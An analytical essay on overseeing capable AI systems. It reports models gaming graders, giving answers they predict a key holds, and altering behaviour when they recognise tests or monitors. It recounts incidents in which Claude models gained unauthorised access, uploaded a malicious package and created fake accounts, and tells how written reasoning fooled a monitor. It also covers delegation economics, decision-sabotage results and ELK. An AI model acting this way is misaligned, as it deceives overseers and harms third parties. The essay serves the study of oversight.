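Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct:

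| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators in the first row had two answers to choose from and did worse than chance. In the same set-up, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, some of them based on invented evidence, and their flawed programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

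The time limits probably explain much of this. A 3,700-word passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so nobody could have read it properly in three. The programming model also trained on a stand-in for human ratings, which approved any program that passed two very simple tests, but it agreed with the evaluators nearly as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). The experiment is therefore good evidence about overseers who are short of time, as most reviewers at software companies are, and weaker evidence about overseers who can take a week.

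Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but in this study it did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a model with a planted flaw has two ways of behaving, and its internal activity differs between them. A model that has drifted towards convincing answers may have only one way of behaving, and its internal activity may not show which answers are wrong.

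Models this small may not have predicted their evaluators in much detail, since training kept whatever scored well. A more capable model can work out what a grader will accept in a case it has never seen. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation that searched its models' training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. A classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Claude Mythos 5's episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing. In another 15.5%, it guessed what the answer key contained. In one of these, it settled on 7 as the correct answer and then gave 6, because it thought the key probably had 6.

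That last example is small, but it is hard to explain as a lack of ability, because the model replaced the answer it believed was right with the one it predicted the grader had. A ministry that rewarded forecasts for matching its own expectations could expect its planner to do the same. Such reasoning did not become more common during training, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage it.

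### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Overseers have evidence besides a model's answers. Most capable models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or monitoring programs can read it. If a model writes "the tests won't check this", its developer learns something useful and will naturally want to train the model to stop thinking that way.

Suppose the developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. If the shortcuts still earn high scores, training may well favour the second option.

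An overseer who counts only the admitted shortcuts will call the training a success whether the model has stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped admitting them. The model need not intend to hide them, because training that penalises admissions leads it to write fewer of them. One solution is not to penalise what the model writes in its reasoning. This is awkward for overseers, who must read things they dislike without training directly against them, but otherwise they lose the evidence.

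A model may change what it writes if it expects to be monitored. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring, says that when OpenAI told its agents in tests that a monitor was watching, they wrote out noticeably less of their reasoning. This need not mean the agents were hiding something, but it leaves overseers with less information either way.

### What a pass is worth

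Suppose the ministry runs the planner through a simulated winter before letting it plan for a real one. Officials initially estimate a 10% chance that it is badly aligned. A well-aligned planner would pass the test 95% of the time and a badly aligned one 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such planners, 900 would be well aligned, and 855 of those would pass. The other 100 would be badly aligned, and 20 of those would pass. So 20 of the 875 planners that pass are badly aligned, and a pass lowers the officials' estimate from 10% to 2.3%.

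Suppose that badly aligned planners recognise every test and behave well during it, so that they also pass 95% of the time. Then 950 planners pass, and 95 of them are badly aligned, so passing the test leaves the officials' estimate at 10%.

Both results come from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that the planner is badly aligned after it passes:

odds after = odds before × (pass rate of bad planners ÷ pass rate of good planners)

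If bad planners recognise a share r of the tests, their pass rate is 0.20 + 0.75r. A pass still lowers the estimate to 6.3% if they recognise half of the tests, but only to 9.3% if they recognise nine in ten.

More tests help a great deal in the first case. If the planner passes three simulated winters, and its chances of passing each are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. In the second case, where bad planners recognise every winter as simulated, the estimate stays at 10% however many tests the planner passes. A failure raises the estimate to 64% in the first case but leaves it at 10% in the second.

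The damage comes entirely from bad planners behaving differently when they recognise a test. A well-aligned planner that recognises every simulated winter and acts as it would in a real one does no harm to the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) therefore separates evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from "evaluation invariance" (behaving the same way whether or not the system believes it is being tested).

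A system that recognises a test weakens it more when the testers want to know what the system is willing to do than when they want to know what it can do. Pilots know when they are in a flight simulator, but airlines still learn a lot from watching them, because an airline is testing whether a pilot can land with one engine and already assumes that she wants to.

### How often models recognise tests, and what it changes

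Evaluation awareness is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence from pre-release testing that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one of the pre-release tests, 凤凰网 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

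The 96% figure comes from tests alone, so it can't show how much the model's suspicion weakened them. Suspicion weakens a test only if the model suspects a test at a different rate in ordinary use. A model that had the same suspicion in 96% of its real work would be unable to tell tests from real work, and a badly aligned one would have to behave well in both to avoid discovery. The figure also measures how often the model considered whether it was being tested, which is different from how often it concluded that it was.

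Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Investigators examine a model's internal activity during automated audits, and an AI judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. According to cheema, the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic's published assessment gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much. If the model became more cautious in those transcripts, the audit would overstate how cautious it is elsewhere, which would be worrying, but if it became more careless because it thought nothing was at stake, the audit would understate its caution.

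*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides evidence for the first possibility. It used a honeypot, a test environment containing a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, which described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days and tested only the change that had looked most telling in earlier work. If the result holds up, a developer whose test prompt included that line would have seen Fable 5.2 take the shortcut about a fifth as often as it does without the line.

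By contrast, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially shifted its success rate. Telling it an incorrect objective also shifted the rate substantially, in the opposite direction.

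These two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour both mentioned a test and described what it measured. If the description made the difference, a model's ability to predict what overseers are looking for is a bigger problem for them than its ability to recognise a test. A model that predicts this wrongly may do badly on a test of caution because it mistakes the test for one of persistence. If it predicts correctly, it will do well, and the testers will have trouble telling whether it would have done well without the prediction.

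### When models took the real world for a test

In two sets of incidents in 2026, models made the opposite mistake and treated real people and systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all during cybersecurity exercises, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Under the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to reach a security company's database.

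Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for its attacks. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. By then, researchers had replayed the episode from various points with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often, and it stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the history, those copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system.

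The model also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its response. Anthropic describes the model's answers as inconsistent, so they don't establish that it had a settled strategy. But the result is still a problem for anyone who plans to learn what a model believes by asking it.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. When the monitor read the whole transcript, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half of them. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

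The second set of incidents happened at UK AISI in July 2026. Testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code's acceptance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

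The institute then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

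A developer can always explain away a failed test by saying that the model thought it was fake, and sometimes this will be true. That possibility makes a failure less informative. Suppose well-aligned planners are careless when they correctly conclude that a winter is simulated, so that they pass only 70% of the time. A failure then raises the officials' estimate from 10% to 23% instead of 64%, but the estimate still more than doubles. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

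### Recognition without deceit

None of this establishes that the models were plotting against their overseers. A model that recognizes a test has simply formed a correct belief. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and no goal beyond the exercise. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, tried to abandon the task but could not, and tried to give up seven more times during the run. The institute's incident is harder to excuse because fake accounts deceive people, though the people deceived were strangers rather than the model's testers.

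Clear instructions also worked on at least one model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model acted against the company in about 69% of runs. With extra evidence that the company was real, the rate was almost the same, at 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

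Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The British institute can't rule out that newer models were more careful because they recognised the evaluation (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

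Some of Anthropic's evidence favours the training explanation. In its simulations, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the situation was fake, and less likely to do serious harm even when they reached that conclusion. If they had behaved better only because they spotted the test, they should have concluded more often that the situation was fake. But this argument relies on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and Anthropic had just found that Mythos 5's written statements were a poor guide to what it believed.

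The improvement also looks smaller over a longer period. The older Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs, so Mythos 5 was more an exceptionally bad model than part of a steady decline in harmful actions. In September 2026, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

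Comparing tests with real use would help settle such disputes, and OpenAI has started to track the difference directly. The ministry could do something similar by letting the planner manage one town's gas supply and checking whether it behaves as it did in the simulated winters. The planner's first week managing the whole country's supply would be harder to check in advance, because no earlier real week would be like it. A planner that could recognise a simulation would probably also recognise that this week was real.

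## How reliance on the system's advice shifts decisions to it

Suppose the AI planner runs one town's gas supply without trouble, and the minister then lets it plan for the whole country on the condition that it only advises. No plan takes effect until she or one of her officials signs it. Almost everything she knows about a plan when she signs it comes from the planner, so the planner may have more influence over the result than her signature gives her, even though many people would say that requiring a signature keeps a human in charge.

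### The right to decide and the power to decide

Economists described this problem in companies and governments decades ago. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, "effective control over decisions". Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Real authority can pass to subordinates because they have more information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things, the boss will probably replace it with a worse one.

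In their model, a minister and her planner choose one project from several that look identical until someone investigates them. The best project is worth B to her. At least one is so bad that she would rather do nothing, which is worth zero, than pick blindly. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the planner does with probability e. If she knows, she picks the best one. If only the planner knows, it recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect

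EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers the decisions over which the planner has real authority. If her officials understand 60 of the plan's 3,000 decisions, E is 0.02, and a planner that always knows the answer has real authority over the other 98%. She approves those decisions even if α is tiny, because a small gain is better than nothing. This depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that α is always above zero, so that following the agent never does harm on average. That assumption is reasonable for a company's middle managers, but much of the disagreement about very capable AI systems is over whether it holds for them.

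The formula also shows why a sensible minister might check less as the planner improves. A small increase in E gains her B(1 − eα) per unit. That is 0.6B if the planner knows the answer half the time and α is 0.8, but only 0.05B if it always knows the answer and α is 0.95. Checking is then worth a twelfth as much, and she might reasonably move most of her checkers to other work. But her decision depends on her estimate of α. A planner that can predict which 60 decisions her officials will read could do what suits her in those and follow its own aims in the rest, and that estimate would be too high.

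Some ordinary features of government shift even more decisions to the planner. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. Officials who first look at the plan when it arrives for signature usually have to accept it too. Adding overseers can also weaken control, because if several ministries must all agree before anyone can overrule the planner, they will overrule it less often than one ministry would.

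Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies these ideas to the AI models that companies buy to support decisions, and argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options, even if managers keep the final say. Suppose there are 1,000 workable plans, and the planner's ranking of them is unrelated to the minister's. The planner shows her the three it ranks highest, and she picks the one she likes best. On average, her choice will be better by her own standards than about three-quarters of the 1,000 plans. She chooses freely and may feel she has decided well, but the result is one of the planner's top three whichever she picks, and she will probably never see the plan she would have liked most.

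An AI system can gain authority over decisions without anyone granting it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people may start deferring to a system because it seems more competent than they are, whether or not it is.

### An adviser that wants slightly more gas

Even a minister who reads everything the planner writes may not be able to take it literally. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this problem, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

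Suppose the minister has to decide how many tankers of gas to order. The number she needs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the planner knows it. Training has left the planner favouring orders five tankers larger than she needs, perhaps because its graders minded shortages more than waste. Dividing these numbers by 100, her need ω is uniform on 0 to 1 and the planner's bias b is 0.05. If she orders a, her loss is (a − ω)² and the planner's is (a − ω − b)². The planner's message affects its loss only through her order, and she cannot check whether the message is true.

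If she believed exact figures, the planner would do best to report 45 when she needed 40. Once she learned to subtract five, it would do best to report 50. Exact figures therefore can't remain informative, but vague categories can. If the planner can report only "few", "some" or "many", exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which usually adds more gas than is best even by the planner's own objective.

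For this to work, each category must be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 20 tankers. "Few" covers needs from 0 to about 13 tankers, "some" from 13 to 47, and "many" from 47 to 100. The minister orders the middle of whichever range she hears, which is about 7, 30 or 73 tankers. When the need is on the first boundary, 13.3, the planner's ideal order is 18.3. That is halfway between 6.7 and 30, so the planner gains nothing by switching messages. A fourth category is impossible because the upper three would have to be 20, 40 and 60 tankers wider than the first, and those extra widths add up to more than 100.

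Her average squared error within a range of width w is w²/12, and the need falls in that range with probability w. Her expected loss is therefore

(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.016

This corresponds to a typical error of about 13 tankers, even though the planner has the right number and its preferred number differs from hers by only five. Making the planner more capable would not help, since it already has the answer. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of how leaders take advice from expert bureaucracies, also describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

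### When giving up the decision is rational

If the minister let the planner place the order itself, it would order five tankers too many every time. She would still be better off giving up the decision, because her loss would be b², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses by deciding on its advice.

This is a special case of a more general result in Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to take its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her own uncertainty. A small bias does little harm when the planner acts on what it knows, but much of that knowledge is lost when the planner has to communicate it.

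| Bias b | Most messages that can carry information | Loss if the minister decides on advice | Loss if the planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 (advice is useless) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

When b is 0.3, the planner's target is 30 tankers too high. Even two categories would have to differ in width by 120 tankers, which is more than the whole range, so its advice gives her no information. She does best to ignore it and order 50. Her loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, slightly less than the 0.09 she would lose by letting the planner decide. The two losses are equal when the bias is about 29 tankers.

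The minister benefits from delegating only if she can't take the decision back. If she still had the final say and the planner proposed 45 tankers, she would order 40, and the planner would anticipate this and adjust its proposal. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that in models of this kind, any misalignment leaves the principal willing to override a recommendation. A minister following this logic would therefore let the planner gain real authority and also sign away her formal authority.

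The minister could compromise by keeping only a veto, which is how many people imagine human control of AI would work. But Dessein found that a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A planner that expects a veto has reason to propose a plan that will survive it, even if it knows a better one. The exception for extreme conflict is important because a minister who wants a veto over an AI system is probably less worried about five unnecessary tankers than about a plan that would ruin the country.

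The break-even point also depends on how much her own staff know. If her need could fall anywhere within a range of W tankers, delegating is better than deciding alone whenever the bias is below about 0.29W. With a range of 100, she would delegate to a planner with a bias of up to 29. If her analysts can narrow the range to 10, the limit falls below three, and she should not give this planner the decision. Analysts who understand the gas market therefore protect her even if they know much less than the planner. As the capability gap widens, or as the ministry lets such analysts go, it becomes rational for her to delegate to planners whose aims are further from hers.

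Keeping the decision may have an advantage that this comparison leaves out. She needs more from the planner than truthful advice, because it also chooses what to investigate. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision learns only which action is best for himself. If he only advises, the decision maker discounts advice based on such self-interested research, which can lead the expert to learn things that are equally useful to both of them. Aghion and Tirole find an opposing effect, because subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them have less reason to look for good projects. This may matter less for an AI planner, which could be trained to search just as hard whether or not anyone follows its advice.

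### Nobody knows the bias

All these comparisons assume that the minister knows b. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the planner's bias is 5 tankers and a 10% chance that it is 100. Her expected loss from delegating is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.102, which is worse than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the planner. Delegating is worse even though the average bias is 14.5 tankers, only half the break-even point, because the small chance of a very large bias accounts for almost all of the expected loss. Too much suspicion can also increase her loss. If the bias is 5 tankers, she loses 33 times as much by ignoring the planner as by letting it decide.

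She could estimate the bias by comparing the planner's past recommendations with what the country turned out to need. But she can make only one comparison each winter, and a planner that can predict which decisions she will check may give unbiased recommendations only for those.

The ministry may not have chosen the bias either. Park describes organisations that delegate judgement to a model whose limits an outside vendor has set, through value judgements that are "neither transparent nor renegotiable". He tested four models, including versions of Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, which trains a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. He gave them 20 business decisions with two options each, then changed the context in ways that could justify a different answer. The aligned Llama was much less able to change its recommendation than the unaligned one, and leading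 commercial models were at least comparably rigid. Alignment training also changed which groups the model favoured when it had to rank them. Some of this rigidity is useful because it stops people from talking a model into something dangerous. But when a minister's priorities change, the planner may keep recommending what it recommended before.

Some evidence about today's models is encouraging. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser in Sobel and Crawford's game, and collected almost 40,000 messages. They told each model the true state, its own bias and how it would be scored. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias instead of giving a vague category. When the bias was 0.12, the theory allows only two informative messages, which would score 0.18 on a scale where 1 means complete information.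 The models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it from such a message and recover the right answer. One who takes the message at face value ends up with the true number plus b, exactly as if the model had made the decision. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that had learned the pattern from messages paired with the correct answers. A minister seldom has enough correct answers to do this. Openness was also the models' best strategy against that program, so the experiment can't show what they would do when vagueness works better. They may well be capable of vagueness, since Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct category in 84% to 99% of its messages when the researchers told it how many categories the theory predicts.

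### How far AI systems sway human decisions

In these models, the minister discounts advice exactly as much as she should, but real officials may trust a machine too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to accept an automated system's recommendations even when there is good reason not to.

Automation bias can look like sensible reliance. Suppose the planner is right about suppliers 95% of the time. An official with no other information should approve its choice. But suppose he then gets a phone call that is 50 times more likely when the planner is wrong than when it is right. The chance that the planner is wrong rises from 5% to about 72%. An official who still signs because the planner is usually right shows automation bias. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that officials trust the planner too much. To establish that, one would have to know how often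 they approve its mistakes when they have the evidence to catch them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only if the person can examine the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the approval may be only a formality. Having the system explain itself or state its confidence has not reliably improved how well people and AI systems decide together, though it is the obvious remedy.

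Google DeepMind has tested influence over decisions more directly. It ran the tests for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, the company claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the company's tests of "decision sabotage", models could sway human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

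Barrett and colleagues give no sample size for that range, so it is hard to judge how precise the range is. They also think the test measures persuasion and influence more than stealth, and that time pressure or weak oversight could explain the results. This is a serious objection to using the test as evidence about stealth, but it matters less to the minister. If the planner gets her to adopt its preferred plan, it has real authority over that plan whether it used stealth or persuasion.

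A planner would also have many opportunities to sway major decisions. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 88% of the time. At 56%, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. A single approval can have serious consequences. Barrett and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after one faulty software deployment sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. That case did not involve persuasion by an AI system.

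These percentages don't apply directly to a ministry. An experienced energy official deciding about gas knows things that a test participant may not, and she can wait a week, phone a supplier or ask a colleague who distrusts the planner. If two officials had to approve each decision and the planner swayed them independently, its success rate would fall to between 12% and 31%. It would fall less if both officials read the same summary and found the same argument convincing. But in a ministry, unlike in a short experiment, the planner also works with the same people for months and can learn what persuades each of them. Laboratory results can't establish which of these differences matters more, but they do suggest that it would be unwise to rely on officials noticing when a system has influenced them.

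### Rival advisers

Governments have long dealt with biased advisers by also listening to others who want something different. This can work well in Sobel and Crawford's setting. Suppose the ministry buys a second planner, which favours five tankers fewer than the minister needs. Both planners know that she needs 40, so the first would like her to order 45 and the second 35. The first prefers any order between 40 and 50 to the correct one, and the second prefers any order between 30 and 40. No incorrect order suits both planners better than 40, so they cannot both gain by agreeing on a lie.

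She still has to discourage each planner from lying when the other tells the truth. If one reports 45 and the other reports 40, she can't tell which is lying, but she can announce in advance that she will order 51 tankers if this happens. If the true need is 40, the planner that exaggerated wanted 45, so the order is six more than it wanted, when honesty would have left it only five short. If the true need is 45, the planner that understated it wanted 40, so the order is eleven more than it wanted. With similar threats for other disagreements, both planners do best to tell the truth, and she orders exactly the right amount. This is better than taking one planner's advice or letting it decide.

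However, the threat is hard to believe. Once the reports disagree, she knows that the need is probably 40 or 45, so ordering 51 would be foolish. Planners that predict her well would expect her to back down. She could commit herself by writing the rule into law, but she would then have to follow it even when the disagreement came from an honest mistake.

Less drastic arrangements also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. By filtering those reports, the senior can make it safer for the junior to reveal more. For some degrees of misalignment, the minister then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it, which reverses Dessein's conclusion. Park cites a related finding by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that advocates give selective information,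 but competition limits how much they can distort it because the losing side can appeal. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge, relies on a similar idea.

All of this depends on the advisers having different biases. If both planners favour five tankers too many, they can both report 45, even without communicating, and the minister will have no disagreement to investigate. Two planners from different companies may have learned from similar writing and from graders with a similar dislike of shortages. The minister would then have two apparently independent recommendations for the same wrong number, and would probably be more confident in it than if she had bought only one planner.

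## Building oversight from a prediction of what people would approve

A second planner gives the minister little protection if it shares the first one's bias. She might do better to use the overseer model that any capable planner already has. The planner could predict what she would say about each of its 3,000 decisions and carry out only those it expects her to approve. That would take seconds, whereas her officials have time to understand about 60 decisions. Predicted approval would then replace her signature. How well this works would depend on which of her judgements the planner predicts, and on whether anyone could tell when a prediction was wrong.

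### Which judgement to predict

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed what he called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, perhaps for a few hours. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Because the minister rates actions as well as results, she can object to how the planner gets its results. A planner that pursued only low heating costs would have a reason to hide a cheap but cruel measure from her. An approval-directed planner would also have to predict how she would rate hiding it, presumably very low. She would rate resisting a shutdown low too, so nobody would need a separate rule against it. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If the minister rated plans carelessly, the planner would do mediocre work, whereas a planner with the wrong goal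 would pursue it with all its ability.

The ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose the planner can save a little money by raising the pressure in a pipeline, with a 1% chance of bursting it, and expects the minister to know whether the pipe would hold. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, raising the pressure has an expected rating of 0.99 and leaving it alone has 0.01, so the planner raises it. If she rates raising the pressure 0 when the pipe would burst, but rates leaving it alone at least 0.999 whether or not the pipe would hold, the planner leaves it alone.

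An approval-directed planner is also limited by what its overseer can appreciate. It would reject an excellent measure if she would still think it pointless after a few hours of thought. One remedy is to predict what a wiser overseer would approve. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that its operator would consider good "upon reflection". A formal definition would have to specify who the operator is and what counts as reflection, and neither is easy. If the minister reflected for years, she might come to care about different things.

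Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed a far more ambitious idealisation in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to extrapolate the volition of all humanity by predicting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The system would act on those wishes only where they agreed strongly enough.

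Yudkowsky used "distance" to describe how far an extrapolation of a person's wishes goes. The person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation if someone explained it, would need long education and argument before agreeing with a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wanted distant predictions to have more power to stop an action than to start one. If people's predicted wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the system would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He intended the scheme only as a starting point, whose first task would be to work out what process people would prefer instead.

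| Judgement the system predicts | Evidence for the prediction | Who could find an error |
|---|---|---|
| The minister's rating today | Her past ratings and decisions | The minister, by rating the same action |
| Her rating after a few hours' thought | Actions she has studied for that long | The minister, if she spends the hours and has the right facts |
| Her rating after years of reflection | Her present views, and how people's views change as they learn | Perhaps the minister, years later |
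| Humanity's extrapolated volition | Detailed models of people's minds | Nobody directly, except at a short distance |

The judgements lower in the table would be better guides if the system predicted them correctly, but people have fewer ways to check them. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be horrified by some of it, including changes that most people now think were right. The judge's horror would therefore be weak evidence that the extrapolation had gone wrong, and a judge who felt no horror might have missed something.

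### The diamond and the camera

Even the minister's rating after a few hours depends on which facts she has. If she sees only the planner's two-page summary, correctly predicting her approval means predicting what that summary would get her to sign. She needs the planner to report the information it has, but training a system to do this is hard if people can't check its reports.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the difficulty. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and machines. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and approve the sequence if the footage shows the diamond still on its pedestal at the end.

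Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look fine, and people would approve it. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the footage correctly without representing the tampering in its internal calculations. The researchers therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

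The training needs correct answers, and people can supply them only for cases they understand. They might use cases in which a weak AI system runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answer every time:

- A *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

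When a strong system later fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. Training can't separate the two reporters beforehand because both have the same loss. Loss measures how far a model's answers are from the ones people supplied, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and get 1% of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches every label, including the 100 wrong ones, while a perfect direct translator is penalised on those 100 cases because its answers are correct. Training then favours the human simulator.

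More cameras would help, but a more capable system might find a way to fool those too. Researchers have also tried to reward something that only a direct translator would do. If two futures look identical on camera but the diamond is present in only one, a direct translator gives different answers about them, while a human simulator gives the same answer. One could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter can defeat this by using the predictor's internal calculations as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the possibilities that a person would think consistent with the footage, so its answers vary but contain no information about the diamond.

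This argument does not establish that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, whatever its probability, and they thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate because the predictor has already done the difficult computation. They also hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made wrong answers more convincing, which is a reason to be less optimistic about what happens by default.

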